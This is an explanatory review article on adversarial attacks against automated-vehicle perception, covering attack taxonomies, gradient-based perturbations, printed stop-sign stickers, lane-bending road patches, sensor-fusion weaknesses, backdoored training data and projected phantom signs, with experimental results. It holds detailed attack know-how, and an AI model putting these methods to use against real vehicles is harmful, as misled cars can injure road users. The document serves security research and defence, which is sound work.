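# Adversarial attacks on automated driving perception and the security standards applied to them

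## How an automated vehicle perceives the road and what an attacker can change

Adversarial attacks on automated driving are deliberate attempts to make a vehicle's software misread the road. An automated vehicle carries cameras, usually radar, and often LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In a step called perception, neural networks trained on large collections of road scenes use the sensor data to identify objects, signs and lanes and estimate distances. The networks do well on most ordinary scenes, but a small, well-chosen change to their input can cause a large error in their output. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a web page from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), gives the usual example of a slightly altered stop sign that the software classifies as a 100 km/h speed limit.

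Research on the subject grew quickly after 2017. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), collected 53 papers from the first five years, more than 86 per cent of them on perception. The earliest paper claimed that nobody needed to worry about adversarial attacks on object detection in autonomous vehicles. Within a year, two other papers had demonstrated such attacks with physical objects.

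### One stop sign, from lens to brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h, its camera's image sensor converts light from the sign into a grid of pixel values many times a second. Software filters and calibrates each image and aligns it in time with data from the other sensors. Conventional algorithms can do this work, though the BSI notes that learned models increasingly replace them.

A neural network called the detector then searches the image for objects. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a newer survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, represents the detector's output as a set of triples: a bounding box around the object, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. The system keeps only detections whose score exceeds a threshold, so the later steps receive no information about a stop sign that scores just below it. Some detectors, such as the YOLO family,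 find and name objects in a single pass. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2024) rates the two-step designs as more accurate but says they need more computation, which is a drawback in a car that has to react in time.

A single image is not enough to act on, so a tracker, often another neural network, links the boxes in successive images into one object with a position and a path. If the detector first finds the sign at 50 metres, a camera taking ten images a second records about 36 more before a car at a steady 50 km/h reaches it. The track can continue even if the detector misses the sign in two of those images, so an attacker who causes an error in only one image may achieve nothing.

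Next comes sensor fusion, which combines the camera's result with data from other sensors. LiDAR delivers a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional coordinates where laser pulses bounced back, and a further neural network usually finds the objects in it. Radar delivers range, angle and speed, with coarser spatial detail but little trouble from fog or rain. Designers can combine these streams at different stages:

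- In early fusion, the system joins raw or lightly processed data before any network looks for objects.
- In mid-level fusion, each sensor's data first passes through its own network layers, and the system then merges the resulting features, commonly on a map of the scene as viewed from above.
- In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the system compares the finished results. It projects the LiDAR box into the camera image and divides the area the two boxes share by the area they cover together. If this ratio exceeds a set threshold, the system treats the boxes as one object.

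The stage at which sensor data are fused affects security. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that early and mid-level fusion let a disturbance in one sensor spread into the shared representation before it is checked, while late fusion keeps separate outputs that software can compare. Khan and colleagues add that the comparison rule then becomes a target itself. When the camera detector misses a parked lorry, LiDAR can still register a large solid object in the lane, but fusion helps less when the detector misses a stop sign. LiDAR can register the plate and pole, which alone give the car no reason to stop, but the colour and lettering come from the camera. Some cars also have no LiDAR. Gupta and Passerone contrast Tesla's camera-based system with the robotaxis of Waymo and Zoox, which carry cameras, LiDAR and radar.

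The perception software outputs a list of objects with positions, speeds and class labels. The planning software combines this list with the car's location and a forecast of how other road users will move. The location comes from satellite positioning, motion sensors and often a detailed map, and the forecast commonly comes from neural networks. The planner then computes a trajectory, a series of points with a speed and acceleration at each, which in this case should end at the stop line. The control software converts the required deceleration into a brake command.

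In 2022 Shen and colleagues reported that industrial systems overwhelmingly kept these steps separate so that engineers could debug each one and write safety rules into the planner by hand. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) describes a trend towards end-to-end designs, in which one trained model goes from sensor data to a planned path or directly to the controls. Such a model may have no explicit "stop sign" entry to inspect or compare.

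In the modular design, each step treats the previous step's output as correct, so if the detector misses a sign, the system may never issue a brake command. But Shen and colleagues point out that the object may be too far away for the error to matter yet, or that tracking may compensate for it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving? (2023)* tested representative object-hiding attacks from earlier work with the whole driving system in the loop and found that none caused a collision or a traffic violation.

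### Who is watching the road

Whether a person can catch the error depends on the level of automation. SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels by the roles of the human and the system.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn or intervene briefly | Drives |
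| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task under stated conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task under stated conditions, with no human fallback | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Performs the whole driving task everywhere | Nothing |

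Levels 1 and 2 cover advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), which leave the human responsible for driving. Levels 3 to 5 cover automated driving systems (ADS). Automatic emergency braking also depends on perception, but it falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment.

At level 2, an attentive driver who sees the stop sign will brake even if the software misreads it. But the levels describe intended roles, and SAE International says explicitly that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver, so a level 2 car may have nobody watching the road. At level 3, the driver may legitimately look away and relies on the system to request a handover. Heavy rain often gives the system a reason to issue that request, such as a blurred image or sensors that disagree. A successful attack may produce a clean image and a confident wrong label, in which case nothing triggers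 the request. At level 4, there may be nobody in the car to take over.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The most widely used vocabulary for these attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The March 2025 edition of its report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), covers generative AI and predictive AI, its term for models that classify or estimate. Road perception is predictive AI, for which the main attack classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Model extraction is classed as a privacy attack.

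An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, producing an adversarial example, without changing the model. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the pixels accordingly. Without that access, the attacker can still try different inputs and observe the results.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the finished model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, the misbehaviour appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the BSI's example, someone adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note to the training set under a false label, and the model learns to associate the note with that label. The model works normally on signs without a note, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks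 in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input. In the BSI's example, this means the note must be both in the training pictures and on the sign the vehicle later sees.

Model extraction copies a model's function or its weights. It causes no accident by itself, but an attacker can test attacks on the copy in private, without limit.

### Goals, knowledge, access and time

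NIST sorts attackers' objectives into violations of integrity (wrong outputs), availability (late or missing outputs) and privacy. Most research on attacks against automated driving concerns integrity, which Khan and colleagues divide further. An attacker can hide a real object, create one that does not exist, or make the system mislabel one, either as a specific wrong class or as any wrong class. The attacker can also shift an object's bounding box so that the system places a car in the wrong lane.

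Attacks can do harm without causing a crash. Shen and colleagues list traffic violations and what they call mobility degradation, where a phantom obstacle or a traffic light misread as red leaves a vehicle stuck in the road. Attacks on availability delay the system, for instance by flooding the tracker with false boxes until its output comes too late.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. White-box access to a commercial car is a strong assumption, but NIST justifies white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case. Black-box attackers can use a method called transfer, in which they build the adversarial example on their own model and hope that it also works on the target.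 Chi and colleagues consider transfer the realistic case for commercial vehicles, because attackers can use open-source models in place of the vehicles' confidential networks.

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles (2024)* found that studies of attacks on whole vehicles typically assume the attacker knows everything about the model and almost nothing about the system around it. This assumption is fair for studying the model, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed against a car on sale. Khan and colleagues find the gap between experiments and real conditions widest for LiDAR and radar, where most attacks assume white-box knowledge, while black-box results come largely from cameras. Some of the missing knowledge about the system is easy to get, though. Chi and colleagues note that a car's make, which anyone can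 see, reveals its sensor specifications.

An attacker can intervene at four points: the scene, the sensor, the training data and the model file. The scene is the easiest to reach, since signs and road surfaces are in public places and a printed pattern requires no contact with the car. An attacker can also aim a false signal at the sensor (spoofing). Gupta and Passerone rate the capability this requires as low for cameras, medium for LiDAR and medium to high for radar. Outsiders may be able to reach the training data if a manufacturer uses public datasets or buys data and pre-trained models, which the BSI says makes poisoning more likely. Changing the model file normally requires an insider, a compromised supplier or a break-in.

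Research has concentrated on the first two. In 41 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the attack entered through the sensor input, and only seven studies examined systems that fuse several sensors. Because these figures count papers, they show where researchers with a limited budget could run experiments and are very weak evidence of what criminals would choose.

The attacks also differ in timing. A poisoned model may go into service long after the tampering. A sticker stays in place and can affect every passing car that runs a susceptible model, whereas a laser attack needs equipment aimed at one vehicle at the right moment. Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually.

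### Rain, attackers and network intruders

Safety, security and robustness overlap in everyday use but have distinct meanings here. Safety means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low, whatever the cause. Security means protection against people who try to cause a failure. Robustness means that the output of a model or system stays correct when its input changes. NIST uses the term for withstanding attacks, while Gupta and Passerone also apply it to bad weather and changing road conditions. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes the testers tried.

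Heavy rain hides signs, scatters laser light and lowers confidence scores, but it is a safety problem rather than an attack because nobody directs it at the model's weak points. A test on thousands of rainy images estimates how often the model fails in similar rain. Even a low average failure rate doesn't rule out a successful attack, because an attacker needs only one change that works. Conversely, a model hardened against stickers may still fail in fog. NIST leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its taxonomy for this reason, and Gupta and Passerone treat weather as a condition that can strengthen or mask an attack. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a failure was accidental or deliberate, since mud and a printed imitation of mud may look much the same in a recorded image.

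In a conventional intrusion, an attacker who reaches the CAN bus, the internal network over which a car's control units exchange messages, can forge a command without misleading any model. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe the defences against such attacks as relatively mature. These defences do little against a sticker on a sign, because the attacker hasn't broken into the car's systems and the camera is correctly sending an authentic picture of the altered sign. An intruder might also interfere with perception by replacing the model file or changing images on their way from the camera to the detector. NIST assigns attacks on the underlying computer platform to traditional cybersecurity.

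The table below lists the main classes of attack by point of access. The knowledge column gives the attacker knowledge assumed in Khan and colleagues' corpus or NIST's definitions. A real attacker may have more or less.

| Attack class | Point of access | Time | Attacker knowledge | Affected sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with altered signs, stickers or patches | Scene | Deployment | White-box to black-box | Camera |
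| Evasion with projected light, lasers or sound | Scene or sensor | Deployment | White-box to black-box | Camera |
| Evasion with shaped or reflective objects | Scene | Deployment | Mostly white-box or grey-box | LiDAR and radar, sometimes camera |
| Spoofing with false laser or radio signals | Sensor | Deployment | Mostly white-box | LiDAR, radar |
| Coordinated attack on sensor fusion | Scene or several sensors | Deployment | Varies | Camera, LiDAR and radar in combination |
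| Overload or delay | Scene or sensor | Deployment | White-box in driving studies; NIST also describes black-box forms | Camera, LiDAR |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Training data, plus the scene for a backdoor's trigger | Training, with effects in deployment | Control of some training samples | Any sensor whose data trains the model |
| Model tampering | Model file | Training or supply chain | Control of the model's parameters | Any sensor that feeds the model |
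| Model extraction | Queries to the model, or the model file | Deployment | Black-box at the start | None directly |

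## Altered signs, stickers and road markings that mislead cameras

Researchers design most of the altered signs and road patches in the literature using nearly the same calculation that trains a neural network, but they use it to increase the network's errors instead of reducing them.

### Loss and budget

During training, software measures how wrong the network's output is with a number called the loss, then adjusts the network's parameters to make that number smaller. An evasion attack adjusts the input instead, to make the loss larger. If f is the model, x the image, y the correct answer and δ the change to the image, the attacker looks for the δ that achieves

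max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. Without it, the attacker could replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, which would prove nothing about the model. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, while the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Under L∞, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which a person will hardly notice. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80", and minimises the loss for that answer instead.

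*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, introduced a way to find such a change in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓ L measures how fast the loss rises as the corresponding image value increases. Software computes the gradient with backpropagation, which is also used in training. The method keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

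The gradient is accurate only close to the original image, and a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y))).

"Proj" stands for the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the first iterated version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, treated the attack as the inner half of an optimisation problem in which the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after the attacker has maximised it. This is the idea behind adversarial training, a defence covered in a later section. The BSI uses PGD in its audit tests for vehicles.

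*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such attacks on two driving tasks by changing pixels directly in recorded images. One task used openpilot, an open-source level 2 driver assistance system from Comma.ai, whose network estimates the distance to the car in front. The attacks changed only the part of the image showing that car. When the car was within 20 metres, random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres, the one-step method 18 metres and a self-tuning version of PGD 34 metres. At 20 to 40 metres, where the car fills less of the image, the average error under the self-tuning PGD fell to about 8 metres.

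Their other task was stop-sign detection with a YOLOv8 model. The detector found 61 per cent of the signs under the one-step attack, 63 per cent under random noise and 89 per cent under the self-tuning PGD. This is odd because an iterated attack should do at least as much damage as a single step when their budgets are equal. Chen and colleagues link PGD's weak result to their set-up, in which stop signs were the only class, but unequal attack settings could produce the same pattern. The 89 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the detector resists strong attacks.

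### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows the arithmetic. Suppose the input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The model multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the products, and a total above zero means "stop sign". Let the mean absolute weight be 0.02. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255, always against the sign of its weight, lowers the score by

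3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.9.

Each value contributes only about 0.0006, but all the contributions move the score in the same direction. If the original score was 1.5, the model now gives the wrong answer. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel out. Its typical shift is about 0.035 if all the weights have the same magnitude.

Now let the attacker change only 10 per cent of the values, about 307, but by 0.5 each. The shift is

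307 × 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 3.1.

The patch has the larger effect because the changes inside it add up to about 154, against 96 for the faint change across the whole image. A strong, visible change in a small area also usually works better for the attacker on a real road, because a camera will register a sticker but may miss a 3 per cent change in colour, and most people ignore stickers on signs. The attacker can also put the patch where the weights are largest. However, the patch cannot make a pixel 0.5 brighter if it is already nearly white.

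Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. If the explanation were right, an image and its altered copy should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more joins than a path in a random direction. The sum above therefore shows how small changes accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are so easy to mislead.

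### From pixels to print

A perturbation that works in an image file often fails once it is printed. Chi and colleagues write that this usually happens because the printer loses colours, the attacker places the pattern slightly out of position, or the light, background and viewing angle change as the car moves. Researchers disagreed early on about how much this mattered. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a smartphone and found that a classifier still misclassified them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that Lu and colleagues responded in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view, and that two other groups soon demonstrated attacks that worked despite those changes.

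The technique that made the difference is expectation over transformation, which Chi and colleagues trace to Athalye and colleagues. Instead of raising the loss for one image, the attacker raises its average over many versions of the scene:

max E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)], with t drawn at random.

Here t is a transformation such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness, and E is the average over all of them. At each step, the software draws a sample of transformations, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern along the average gradient. A pattern that works from only one angle raises the loss in only a few samples, which has little effect on the average, so the search tends to produce patterns that work from many positions.

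Two more constraints make the result something a person could put on a sign. A mask, a grid of ones and zeros, restricts the changes to a chosen area, because an attacker can cover part of a sign but cannot alter the sky behind it. A penalty for unprintable colours steers the search towards printable ones. A norm on its own is a poor measure of how noticeable the result will be, so researchers often try to make the pattern resemble something familiar, such as graffiti or dirt.

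### The stop-sign experiments

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their optimisation objective has three terms: the size of the masked pattern, a penalty for unprintable colours, and the average loss for the target label over many views of the sign. Some views were synthetic, and others were photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They included photographs because synthetic transformations may miss physical effects.

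The researchers trained two sign classifiers. One distinguished 17 common American signs with 91 per cent accuracy. The other used a German collection in which they had replaced the stop signs with American ones, and it reached 95.7 per cent. In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone in a car, started recording about 76 metres from the sign, approached at up to 32 km/h and classified every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the model gave the attacker's chosen label and had correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position.

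| Alteration | Classifier | Target label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti on a stop sign | American signs | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | German signs | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

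Some of the successes counted in these percentages were narrow. From 1.5 metres away and 45 degrees to the side, the first classifier gave the stickered sign a score of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". This counts as a successful attack, but a system that discards detections below a set confidence might have ignored both labels.

The set-up also favoured the attacker, because Eykholt and colleagues knew everything about both models and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during the optimisation. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70 per cent of cases on the first classifier and 60 per cent on the second. They produced some wrong label, which would be enough for many attackers, in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively. Eykholt and colleagues left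 black-box attacks as an open question. The experiment showed that a few stickers can control a classifier's output over a range of distances and angles. No car acted on the labels, so it did not test whether stickers can make a self-driving car run a stop sign, though people often describe it as proof that they can.

### Detectors and their many boxes

A classifier labels a single cropped image, but the detector in a car has to find the sign first. Lu and colleagues tested Eykholt's altered signs on standard detectors and found that the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017).

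A typical detector scores thousands of candidate boxes of different sizes and positions, and many of them overlap the same sign. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes its close neighbours. If an attack ruins only the best box, the second best takes its place and the sign is still detected. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push all these candidates below the confidence threshold at once, in image after image as the sign grows larger. The attack's loss function must therefore cover all the relevant boxes, for example by adding up their scores or by always attacking the highest.

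The claim in that title held for only a few months, until Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to a YOLO detector. Gupta and Passerone describe ShapeShifter, an attack based on expectation over transformation that made a Faster R-CNN detector consistently report altered stop signs as other objects. They also describe a patch on a car's bonnet that prevented YOLOv3 from detecting the car.

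An attacker who wants a detector to report an object that isn't there has an easier condition to meet, since a single false box above the detection threshold can be enough. AdvRoad, another attack in Gupta and Passerone's survey, uses posters that blend into the road surface and make camera-based 3D object detectors report an obstacle where the poster lies. Its developers tested it physically and found that it worked on several detectors and in different scenes.

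*Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested adversarial patches against traffic light detection, for which the researchers knew of no earlier patch attack. People would easily notice a patch over the lamps, so the researchers placed it directly below the housing, where posters often hang. This can work without covering the light because a detector classifies each bounding box partly from the pixels around it. They evaluated the attack on four datasets and then with printed patches in real settings, using YOLOv8x, a large model of the YOLO family. *Fool the Stoplight* notes, however, that automated vehicles typically combine several sources to recognise traffic lights.

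Adversarial patches on clothing are harder to make effective because they move, bend and turn with the pedestrian. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) argues that earlier patches failed in practice partly because they attacked only one stage of the detector, so the other stages could compensate. Its method, TriPatch, combines one loss that lowers confidence scores, another that pushes bounding boxes away from the person, and a third that interferes with non-maximum suppression. A further term restricts the patch's colours to make it more reliable under different cameras and lighting. The researchers report higher success rates on several detectors than existing attacks achieved.

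### Bending the lane

Attacks on lane detection need a different loss because the network outputs a pair of curves rather than a label. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of these attacks. The researchers targeted the lane-centring function of openpilot, which steers a car along the middle of its lane and which owners can add to more than 80 vehicle models. They designed a road patch that looks like dirt and searched for the pattern that bends the detected lane lines furthest to one side.

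Misreading a single frame barely moves the car. For the car models in question, openpilot can change the steering angle by only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. At 72 km/h, even a command to turn 90 degrees would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived. The attack therefore has to work in frame after frame, and as the car drifts to the left, its camera sees the patch from further left. To account for this, Sato and colleagues included a simple model of the car's motion in the optimisation, which predicts where the car will be and redraws the patch as seen from that position. They limited the patch to shades of grey, kept the real lane lines visible and required the false dirt to be darker than those lines.

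An attack counted as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, an average driver's reaction time to a road hazard, because a driver is supposed to supervise a level 2 system. This meant a sideways shift of 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The researchers digitally inserted the patch into 40 ten-second clips of real driving in California, trying to steer the car once to the left and once to the right in each. Depending on how faint the pattern was, 97.5 to 100 per cent of the 80 attacks succeeded, after 0.9 seconds on average.

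Patch size matters a great deal. The patches in the main tests were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, closer in size to a road repair than to a sticker. Sato and colleagues also compared patches of different lengths with two simpler attacks on the same area. The table gives approximate success rates.

| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch optimised with the motion model | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
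| Road patch optimised for one frame, averaged over positions and angles | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Solid white lines painted on the road | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

The attack in the middle row uses the same lane-bending loss with expectation over transformation, which averages over random views. This clearly worked less well than predicting how the car would respond.

Sato and colleagues showed 100 people the view from the driver's seat 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded. Fewer than 15 per cent said they would take over when they saw either of the two fainter patterns, about the same as for a clean road patch, and fewer than 25 per cent said so for the strongest pattern. People may answer a survey differently from how they would act in a moving car, but the result suggests that drivers don't regard a dirty patch of asphalt as a reason to intervene.

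The researchers could not legally put the patch on a public road, so they tested the physical parts of the attack separately. For the camera test, they printed the road and the patch at a scale of 1:12 and pointed a real openpilot device at them. The device's steering output was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the calculated 23.4 degrees, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The effect held under 12 lighting conditions, from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday. In a driving simulator, with a 70-metre patch, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run.

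Finally, Sato and colleagues drove a Toyota Camry with openpilot at 45 km/h and replaced the lane detector's output with the false output from the simulation. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials and in none of the ten trials without the attack. The lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same false lane data. The collision warning sounded in five trials, on average less than half a second before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated. The trials show how the car behaves once the lane data are wrong, but not that a full-sized printed patch would make them wrong at driving speed. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the whole attack in a single experiment. They also assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the system and footage of the target road.

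The earlier work on a commercial car is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab tried two opposite attacks on lane recognition in a Tesla with 2018 software. The first aimed to hide a real lane line. In a digital image, strong noise around the line hid it, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On a real road, patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest version that worked was so conspicuous that the lab expected a driver to notice it. The lab concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust in this respect, and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken and covered lines.

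The second attack exploited this strength. A network that recognises worn and interrupted lines may also accept marks that are not lines. The researchers put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the self-steering car followed them as a continuation of its lane and headed into the oncoming lane. Later research, with co-authors from the same lab, describes the weakness as over-sensitivity to subtle stickers on the road, according to course slides from KAIST, a South Korean university.

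Sato and colleagues point out that the Tencent test took place where there were no lane lines to conflict with the stickers. Their own figures support this objection, since painting extra white lines along 12 metres of road with real lane lines succeeded in only about 3 per cent of cases, and the Tencent stickers covered less than 5 metres. But drivers do cross intersections with such systems switched on, so the weakness is real even if it is limited to places without lane lines.

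Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override the system at any time and should always be ready to do so. This fairly describes a level 2 driver's duties, but drivers may not be able to react in time if an attack works as quickly as Sato's patch did on openpilot. The patch took effect in 0.9 seconds, while the average driver reaction time is 2.5 seconds. However, nobody has shown that the patch works on a Tesla, and Tencent reported no success rate or timing for its test that would allow a comparison.

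### Attacks on unknown models

Most of these experiments assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internal details. Attackers targeting a car on sale usually develop the pattern on another model and then use it against the car. This can work because networks trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on similar features, so a pattern that disturbs those features in one network may disturb them in another.

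How well an attack designed for one model works on another varies widely. Sato and colleagues tested their road patches on three versions of openpilot's lane detector with markedly different designs. Patches succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on the version they were made for, and 63 per cent of the time on average on the others. All three versions came from the same developer, so the 63 per cent figure may overstate how well a patch would transfer to another manufacturer's system. Sato and colleagues could not test this because they knew of no other production system with public code.

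A pattern optimised against a single model tends to exploit that model's peculiarities, which other models don't share. Xue (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, gives this as the reason why most physical patches transfer poorly. Xue's method, AdvAD, optimises one patch against several detectors together. In simplified form, the attacker maximises a weighted sum of losses,

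w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ,

with one loss for each model, averaged over different views as before. The method adjusts the weights during the search to balance the models' contributions. What remains should be a pattern that exploits weaknesses the detectors have in common, and an unknown detector is more likely to share those. In digital and real-world tests, Xue found that AdvAD outperformed earlier attacks both in its effect and in its transfer to unseen detectors. The comparison is with other attacks on research models, so it doesn't give the odds against a particular car.

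An attacker who can submit images to the unknown model and read its scores does not need to transfer an attack from another model. SimBA, a method that Chen and colleagues describe, picks a direction at random, such as one pixel or one fine wave pattern, and makes a small change along it. If the score for the correct label falls, the method keeps the change; otherwise it tries the opposite change or moves on. After T steps of size ε, the L2 norm of the total change is at most ε√T, so 10,000 steps produce at most 100 times the change of one. Getting the scores is difficult because a car on the road doesn't report them to outsiders. The researchers at Tencent obtained such scores only after breaking into the Tesla's driving computer.

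An attacker without such access must rely on the attack transferring from another model, and has few ways to check beforehand whether it will. The best evidence on transfer comes from tests of commercial sign recognition. A later section covers those tests and whether misreading a sign changes how the car drives.

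## Projected images, lasers and sound aimed at the camera

A camera records a picture of a stop sign much as it records the sign itself, so an attacker who can show the car a picture may not need to know anything about its software. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues define a phantom as a flat image from a projector or screen that a driver assistance system treats as a real object. They tested the Tesla Model X, with two generations of Autopilot hardware, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on device that uses a windscreen camera to display speed limits and warn the driver but does not control the car.

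### Phantom signs and pedestrians

For the pedestrian test, the researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it on cruise control. The car braked from about 29 to 23 km/h. To test a digital billboard without hacking a real one, they stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Demo* that they inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement, for a total of half a second. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road.

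According to *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a WIRED article reprinted by Ben-Gurion University, an image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and 125 milliseconds was enough to fool the Mobileye. The researchers state on their website that a sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla, but this is probably a mix-up with the Mobileye figure. They measured the Tesla's exposure time with a screen two metres in front of the car, so a more distant sign might have to stay visible for longer.

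In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) had already fooled the Mobileye in a similar test. They used a drone with a projector to show a false speed limit sign to a moving car, and the device displayed 90 km/h in a 30 km/h street. In earlier tests with a projector on a tripod and a screen, they had varied the sign to find out which features mattered. The device recognised speed limit signs in the wrong colours, even black and white, but not in any of the seven wrong shapes tested. It read a non-existent limit of 88 as 80 and one of 180 as 110, but did not respond to 150 or 200. The attack worked at every hour of the day but best in the evening and at night, because daylight washes out a projection.

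A flat image can pass as a real object partly because a single camera image contains no direct measurement of depth. A projected pedestrian has the outline and colours that a detector has learned to associate with people, and the training data usually contains real objects but no projections labelled as fake, so a detector that classifies the projection as a person is working as it was trained to. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes a test with projected lane lines, distinguishes phantoms, which exploit a model's intended function, from gradient-based attacks such as PGD, which exploit its vulnerabilities.

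The Tesla braked even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could have contradicted the camera. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the camera alone can trigger braking. The opposite policy is also risky, because a car that ignores anything detected by only one sensor will sometimes ignore a real hazard. The section on defences covers the researchers' detector, which looks for phantoms using only the camera image.

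Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise, told WIRED that the attack would not work on most truly autonomous cars, because LiDAR measures distance regardless of what a billboard shows. His argument is persuasive for a pedestrian projected onto the road, where LiDAR would detect only asphalt, but less so for a stop sign on a screen, because LiDAR detects the same solid surface whether or not the sign is displayed. A map of known signs would probably help more in that case. The Ben-Gurion researchers didn't test a car with LiDAR, so their results don't show whether Miller is right.

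Tesla told them, much as it had told Tencent, that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. An attentive driver can cancel an unnecessary stop only after the car has started braking, and may never have noticed a sign that was visible for half a second.

### From flickering light to coloured stripes

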